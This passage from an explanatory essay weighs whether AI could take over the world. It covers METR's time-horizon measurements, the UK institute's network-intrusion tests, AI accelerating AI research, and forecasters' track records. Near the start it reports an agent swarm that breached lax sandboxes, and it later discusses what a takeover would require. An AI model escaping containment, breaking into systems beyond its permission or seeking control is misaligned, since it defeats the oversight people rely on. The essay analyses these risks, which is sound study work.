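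The warning was a change in Amodei's position on slowing AI development. In January he had already called AI an existential risk but thought slowing it was basically impossible, according to *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026). Puel attributes the change to the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build better AI.

In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) reported that some experts doubted such a botnet was feasible. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, thought Amodei's warning didn't go far enough. Others had dismissed earlier warnings of this kind as a way to stir up excitement about AI, and Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. That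 is a good reason not to take Amodei's word for it, but METR investigated the attack separately, so the description of the swarm doesn't depend on him.

Vishal Misra, a computing professor, made a more specific objection in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026). Misra said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security of the sandboxes was extremely lax, much as LeCun had argued. The point about training concerns the agents' motives, not their ability. The point about security does bear on ability, since weak security takes less skill to breach. How reassuring that is depends on how much of the internet is also poorly secured.

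Even if Amodei is right, AI systems that took over the internet would not necessarily have taken over the world. Ortutay writes that an internet takeover might include attacks on electrical grids, water systems and banks, and recalls the faulty software update that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals worldwide in 2024. People recovered from that within days. A botnet that resisted removal would be far worse, but people could still disconnect, wipe and rebuild the machines. To take over the world, AI systems would have to stop people from ever doing this.

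The period in Amodei's warning runs from March to September 2027. He warns about what a swarm could be capable of, so he could be right even if no such attack happens.

### How long "not now" lasts

The evidence that AI systems can't take over now is best for Anthropic's models up to 15 July 2026, because outside reviewers examined the company's case and agreed with its conclusion. METR's four-company assessment covers Google, Meta and OpenAI only up to March, and the strongest models of December 2026 are newer than the ones it covered. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the UK institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though nobody was defending the network.

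For these newer models, the case that they can't take over depends less on published tests than on how much more they would have to do. Breaking into an undefended network is only one step on one possible route. A system would also have to keep permanent control of power stations, chip factories and armies while the people who run them tried to take them back, and nothing in the tests or incidents of 2026 comes close to that. So very probably no AI system that the public knows about in December 2026 can take over the world. This is less certain for models that companies haven't released, since outsiders know little about them.

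Such results describe what AI systems can't do now, so no number of them can show that AI systems will never be able to take over. They don't even cover much of 2027. When METR published its four-company assessment in May, it expected the situation to change substantially within months, and it tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

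## How quickly have AI capabilities changed?

Between 2019 and 2025, the length of the software tasks that the best AI systems could complete doubled about every seven months, and more recently it has doubled about every four months. These figures come from METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and cover tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. AI systems do much worse at messier work, and it is harder to tell how fast they are improving at it.

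### How METR measures a time horizon

A benchmark score of 70% doesn't tell you what kind of work a system could take over from a person. So Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring AI systems in units of human working time. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to find it:

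1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as quickly as possible. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times, usually with the same instructions and tools as the people. Reviewers check the results for cheating.
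3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for tasks of each length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the answer is one half. Suppose that $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1. The agent would then complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Only the ratio of $t$ to $h$ matters, because METR fits success against the logarithm of task length, so the step from one hour to two is as big as the step from ten to twenty.

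A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, though people often misread it as the time the system can work by itself. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. An agent also doesn't succeed half the time at every task near its horizon. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

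### From minutes to a working week

The first published estimate, in March 2025, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes. In January 2026, METR recalculated the series using 228 tasks instead of 170. The first five rows below come from that recalculation, published in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from reporting by The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

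| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
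| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | not given |

The doubling time depends on the start date and the tasks used. With the new tasks, METR got a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. With the old tasks, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days. The latest figure, which Faisal also reports, is about 3.6 months.

A small difference in doubling time has a large effect on dates. A working month is about 167 hours. Going from one hour to 167 takes

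$$\log_2 167 \approx 7.4 \text{ doublings},$$

which is about 52 months at seven months each, or 30 months at four. If we start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI systems would reach a working month around June 2029 at the slower rate and around August 2027 at the faster one.

A 40-hour working week is 5.3 doublings from one hour, so AI systems would reach it in early 2028 at the slower rate and in November 2026 at the faster one. GPT-6 Astra had reached it by November 2026. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks again that month, but the slower rate now looks clearly too slow for work of this kind.

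### How long "AI cannot do this" has lasted

By METR's figures, when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, no AI system could complete even half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. That remained true for nearly two years, until Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same claim about five-hour tasks would then have held for nine months, until Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. A claim about 40-hour tasks made that month would have held for a year at most.

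In 2020, Bender and Koller predicted that pure language models couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", but the prediction proved wrong within the year.

Computer security provides a more recent example. The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into even the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had each compromised its hardest network, without human help, in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

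The conditions favoured the models in some respects. Their usual safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. But the institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. Between the spring and the end of the year, AI therefore became able to break into a hardened network that nobody was watching. These tests don't show whether it can break into one with alert defenders.

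These cases are a selected sample, like the stories about Newcomb and Rutherford. They show that such a statement can become outdated within months, but not how often that happens.

### Cheaper answers

The price of a given level of performance has also fallen quickly, and an ability matters more when many people can afford it. In *The plunging price of thought*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 now would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that this is four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell and 18 times as fast as the cost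 of lithium batteries fell.

Their best-known example is more extreme than the average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test at about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the drop at roughly 725-fold. If the price had fallen at a steady 13-fold a year, it would have dropped only about 47-fold in 18 months.

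Customers' bills haven't necessarily fallen. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 21,024 posted prices and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and the amount of text they produced grew faster than its price fell. Roodman measured the lowest price of a fixed level of performance, while Zhu's per-task figure reflects customers' move to models that do more work on each task. Roodman's figure is more relevant to what AI systems could do if somebody ran a great many of them, though it covers only abilities that benchmarks can score.

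### AI that speeds up AI research

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

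"Twice" is a rough estimate. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. An increase of 1.1 times would be almost no acceleration. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders also have to judge the estimate largely from the weaker evidence.

If the estimate is right, progress could feed on itself. Suppose that one major advance takes 12 months, and that each advance makes research twice as fast. The next takes six months, the one after that three, and the total is

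$$12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 24 \text{ months},$$

however many advances there are. This is why extrapolating a compounding speed-up can give startling results. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted version.

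The calculation is naive because it assumes that nothing else slows research down. Experiments take time to run on real chips, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that time. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), who finds the study alarming and convincing, regrets in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, which is the evidence an outsider would most want before believing that the compounding will continue.

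### Clean tasks and messy work

METR notes that most jobs are not a series of well-specified tasks, and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project or the people could do in two hours. Its researchers also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a computer ran a set of tests.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and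 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which gave six models tasks from its own daily work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

One explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed. It works well when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. The most striking results are the mathematical proofs that AI produced in October and November 2026. Reinforcement learning is much harder to use when success takes months to recognise, as when choosing a new research direction.

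The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is large enough to discredit the most famous charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons at 80% success estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

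A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, messy work would follow the same curve 20 months behind if each doubling takes four months, or 35 months behind if each takes seven. If the gap keeps growing, ability at real work is improving more slowly than the benchmark curve, which is then a poor guide to it even after allowing for a lag. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

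Four months of data from one company can't settle this. The comparison also has a technical problem, since some real tasks may be impossible with the information available. If more than a fifth of them were, no system could reach 80% success. Evidence from other fields points the other way. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in tasks such as self-driving and using a computer, though at very different levels. Those were still benchmarks, so Naam's objection applies to many of them too.

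### Beyond the tested range

Long tasks are expensive to time. METR's January set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but people had done only five of them under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the rest. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also matter more as models solve nearly all the tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

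*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that even the middle of the range, from one to four hours, had only 14 tasks, though most of the progress of 2025 took place there. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could have trained its models on similar problems even without meaning to.

Tenfold increases in task length may not all be equally difficult for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons look less impressive, but it applies less to the growth since 2025, when time horizons were already above 30 minutes.

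If METR overestimated every horizon by the same factor, its estimate of the doubling time would be unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that size is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that the analysis couldn't test for.

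### What could slow the growth

Exponential growth in the real world always stops eventually. More capable models have so far needed more computing power, which requires chips and electricity, and new chip factories and power stations take years to build. A company can spend a growing share of its money on computing for a while, but not indefinitely.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, uses this kind of reasoning to predict a slowdown. It attributes the recent pace, about a tenfold increase a year instead of threefold, to companies expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base. A company can raise reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its computing, a 50-fold increase, only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power. The post predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That had not happened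 by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year, but the prediction also covers 2027.

Data could also limit progress. Developers can generate large numbers of programming problems and check the answers automatically, but they can't do this for diplomacy or running a hospital. If further progress depends on that kind of work, it may be much slower than in the recent figures. AI that speeds up research has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect will be stronger.

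We can't tell from the curve when growth will end, because growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-shape, and the first part of an S looks almost exactly like an exponential. METR says it has seen no sign of slowing, but it also explains that when someone fits an S-curve to such data, tiny differences in the measurements can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. The data are compatible with a ceiling just above today's systems and with one far beyond them.

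### From present incapacity to the future

The fact that no AI system can do something yet is fair evidence that none will in the next few years if AI is improving slowly, but very weak evidence if such failures are disappearing within months.

However, fast growth doesn't show that AI systems will ever be able to take over. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour through the air in 1903, and an X-15 rocket plane reached 4,520 in 1967. That is 7.2 doublings in 64 years. If top speeds had kept doubling at that rate, pilots would be flying at more than 400,000 miles an hour by 2026. Instead, the X-15 still holds the record for a crewed, powered aeroplane, and airliners fly about as fast as they did in the 1960s.

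Also, no point on METR's scale corresponds to a takeover. A system with a time horizon of one working month could complete half of the month-long software tasks in a test where nobody was trying to stop it. To take over, AI systems would have to gain and keep control of things that people own and would fight to get back. Nobody can time a skilled professional doing that, so we can't measure how long a task it is, and projecting more doublings doesn't help.

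## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress?

Forecasters have been wrong about AI in both directions. Several founders of the field expected human-level machines by the 1980s or 1990s, which was far too soon. Since about 2021, most people who made careful forecasts have underestimated progress, especially in mathematics.

### Early optimists and early sceptics

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. They were all badly wrong about the dates, but the chess prediction came true about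 29 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the optimists were wrong about much more than dates. In a 1965 report for RAND, he compared AI to alchemy. He argued that human skill depends on intuition that nobody can write down as rules, and he pointed out that chess programs couldn't beat even amateurs. Two years later, a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus. AI researchers were delighted, but he protested that he had only described the programs of the day. His critics had treated a claim about what computers couldn't yet do as a claim about what they could never do, although he did then call his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Dreyfus was largely right that hand-written rules would fail to capture common sense. Researchers got around the problem by building systems that learn from examples.

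Geoffrey Hinton famously overestimated AI progress in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ and train them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists his prediction as a miss. By September 2026, the site had judged five of the eleven well-known forecasts it follows. Four were overestimates, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth correctly predicted that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school students, by 2025.

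A forum post, *2025 in AI predictions*, also found that most of the predictions it checked were too optimistic about AI. In early 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Someone else gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Gary Marcus, by contrast, correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks that year. But according to the post, people who make notable predictions about the next year or two tend to be the ones who expect AI to be impressive, since few people would share a prediction that little will happen.

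To avoid that problem, researchers can choose the forecasters first and ask them all the same questions. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. After ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers and judged that, overall, they had got the pace "just right".

Later forecasts did worse. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores, including on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems. The forecasters' median for June 2025 was 52%, when the best AI system at the time of the forecast scored 6.9%. Google's Minerva passed 50% in June 2022, three years early. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the first results were far higher than the forecasters had thought likely, and that Steinhardt and other experts had also underestimated progress. According to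 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved by the second year, but superforecasters (people with a record of accurate probability forecasts on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics) continued to underestimate progress.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a much larger test. It asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that they worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

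By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The results in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* include the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI then achieved:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
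| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One surprise doesn't make someone a bad forecaster, because about one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance should happen. Large groups of people can be very good at estimating probabilities. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and found that events with a market probability of 10%, for example, happened about 10% of the time. The tournament forecasts look bad because all four AI results were surprises in the same direction.

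The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times as much.

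Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple methods: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, but assuming no change would have been very inaccurate for AI benchmarks.

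Forecasters have shown the same weakness in other fields. In earlier research on political and economic forecasts, Philip Tetlock, who later helped to identify superforecasters, found that experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past rates. *Long range subjective probability* says reviewers exaggerated how badly those experts did, since Tetlock hadn't shown that they were no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees.

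The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on long-term dangers deserved more trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the settled questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Neither people who worry about AI nor people who don't can therefore claim that the better forecasters in the tournament agreed with them.

### Forecasts for 2025

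Forecasters who follow AI closely did much better over a single year. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited its readers to forecast 2025, and 421 people answered. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
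|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench was too high. The forecast for Cybench was the furthest off. Epoch suspects that many people didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and that some expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test.

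The median FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made after it were about 10% too high.

The respondents did worse at predicting AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for the danger of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse to "high", and it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

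Many forecasters also gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of these ranges would contain it. Slightly more than 80% did for three of the benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue, so the forecasters were overconfident about revenue.

This group was unusual in that half of them expected, by 2030, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. On most of these questions, they still didn't overestimate AI. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected them later.

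### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

The most recent comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), in which the writer Benjamin Todd looked back in October over 18 months of forecasts. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. He found that the leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect progress too soon, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a good forecast would have been six to 18 months.

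Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, the scenario that Shahin Kaveh criticised, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in that scenario, but it is still one of the most accurate forecasts.

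AI has progressed in mathematics faster than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts, reports a median 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. But Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one, the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted rapid progress of this kind, but Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

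Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most forecasters but still underestimated its progress. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, and expected it to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had already scored 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd predicted a score of 23% for the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% at the end of 2025. AI's time horizon at 80% success, however, seemed on course to reach the six hours that Todd had predicted, whereas most people had expected three. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

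Part of the trouble with benchmarks is that they rise along an S-shaped curve. Suppose that steady progress doubles a system's odds of solving a problem every six months. A system that starts at 2% then scores

$$2\%,\; 4\%,\; 8\%,\; 14\%,\; 25\%,\; 40\%,\; 57\%,\; 72\%.$$

If you drew a straight line through the first two scores, you would expect 16% at the end. Todd admits he made roughly this mistake because he didn't appreciate that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Advice to "extrapolate the trend" therefore needs to specify which scale to use.

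Ajeya Cotra's results for 2026 were more mixed. In January, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. By August, according to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics, a bit ahead at playing and designing games, and roughly on schedule in video and in organising events. Several systems had achieved perfect scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, but none was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than predicted.

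### How many separate mistakes were these?

A long list of underestimates looks like overwhelming evidence of bias, but many of them have the same causes. Take the tournament's four AI results. If they had been independent, the probability that the superforecasters' figures gave to all four together would have been

$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023 \approx 0.00003,$$

or about 1 in 32,000. But a model that is unexpectedly good at one test is usually good at the others too. If a single development were behind all four, their joint probability could be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The same calculation for the experts gives a range from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 12. The truth lies somewhere between these extremes, so the superforecasters' misses are somewhere between rather embarrassing and astonishing.

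One shared cause may have been low expectations for spending on AI. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament participants' forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6 to 11% a year, the experts expected 6 to 20%, and Epoch estimated 34 to 91%. Over three years, growth of 11% a year increases spending by 37%, whereas growth of 91% a year multiplies it by about seven. Anyone who expected spending to grow so slowly would naturally expect slower progress on every benchmark.

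The forecasters overlap too. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both the tournament and the expert panel, and Todd was on the panel. The forecasters could also read one another's arguments and the same news.

Another problem is that a question about when AI will do something is settled at once if AI succeeds early, but stays open for years if it succeeds late. Scoring such forecasts early therefore overstates how often forecasters underestimated AI. This affects the questions about the Olympiad and the Millennium problems, but not those about a benchmark score on a fixed date, where forecasts were also often too low. Even with these allowances, recent forecasters probably do tend to underestimate AI on tasks with clear answers, though they have not shown the same tendency for everything AI might do.

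### From benchmark scores to a takeover

Forecasts of benchmark scores bear on takeover only indirectly, because they are about whether AI will gain certain abilities by a certain date. A takeover also depends on what people connect AI systems to, whether the systems seek power, and how well people resist. None of the settled questions measured those things.

Cotra did not automatically raise the probability of more extreme milestones, such as AI systems becoming more valuable to an AI company than its whole technical staff, after seeing AI reach the earlier ones ahead of schedule. Cotra gives a good reason for this caution. Tasks that are easy to specify make good forecasting questions, but they are also disproportionately easy for AI. The wedding task is closer to the work a takeover would involve, and AI was not ahead of schedule on it.

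Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, had similar results with a story about the future that he wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He reviewed how it had turned out in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had correctly foreseen chatbots, AI agents and the American restrictions on selling chips to China. But he expected far more AI propaganda than there seems to have been, and he expected companies to build chip factories faster than they did.

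Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo used to believe this but now calls it a myth. He pointed out that he had correctly predicted that there would be no self-driving cars and had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. His forecasts are only one person's, and the tournament's climate results fit Collier's suggestion better. Participants underestimated progress in software and overestimated progress in physical machines. If that pattern is general, AI systems might acquire the abilities for a takeover sooner than forecasters expect, but the factories and robots later. That delay would matter less if people were still running factories for the AI systems.

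No group has been shown to make reliable judgements about AI takeover. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander writes that AI systems now forecast ordinary events, such as election results, as well as or better than the best human forecasters, but that researchers don't yet know how much of this success carries over to unusual questions.

### Underestimation and the word "never"

A record of underestimating AI should lower our confidence in claims about what it won't do. Suppose that you begin 80% sure that superforecasters are well calibrated about AI, so that events they give a 2.3% chance happen 2.3% of the time. You also allow a 20% chance that they are overconfident and that such events really happen 15% of the time. Then AI reaches the gold-medal standard. Your probability that they are overconfident should rise to

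$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.15}{0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.8 \times 0.023} \approx 62\%.$$

If these forecasters give another AI achievement a 2.3% chance, a reasonable estimate would be about 10%. It would have been about 5% before they were surprised, so one surprise roughly doubles the estimate, though the inputs to this calculation are invented. The adjustment applies to achievements like the ones they have already misjudged, not to every estimate of a takeover.

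"Never" requires far more confidence than a figure of 2.3% provides. To justify it from forecasters' track records, you would need about 3,000 comparable forecasts that something had almost no chance, without a single failure. By the rule of three, you could then be reasonably sure that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such forecasts fail. No forecaster has anything like that record for AI, and one built from questions about the next few years would be weak evidence about the next few centuries. Experts' long-range estimates also change a great deal. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

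The optimists' mistakes don't much help the case for "never" either. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that Musk has said almost every year since 2015 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. That record is a strong reason to distrust his dates, but repeated failure doesn't show that the goal is impossible, just as it didn't with early flying machines.

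The tournament's next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will have missed by a wide margin again. Otherwise, their forecast will look better than the experts', but it covers only the years up to 2030.

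## How likely do experts think an AI takeover is?

Most experts who give a number think an AI takeover is unlikely, but only a minority put the chance at zero. In the main surveys, median estimates for an AI disaster on the scale of a takeover range from about 0.4% to 12%, while individuals have given answers from almost zero to near certainty. Hardly any of these estimates are for takeover itself, so it matters which question each group answered.

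### What the questions ask

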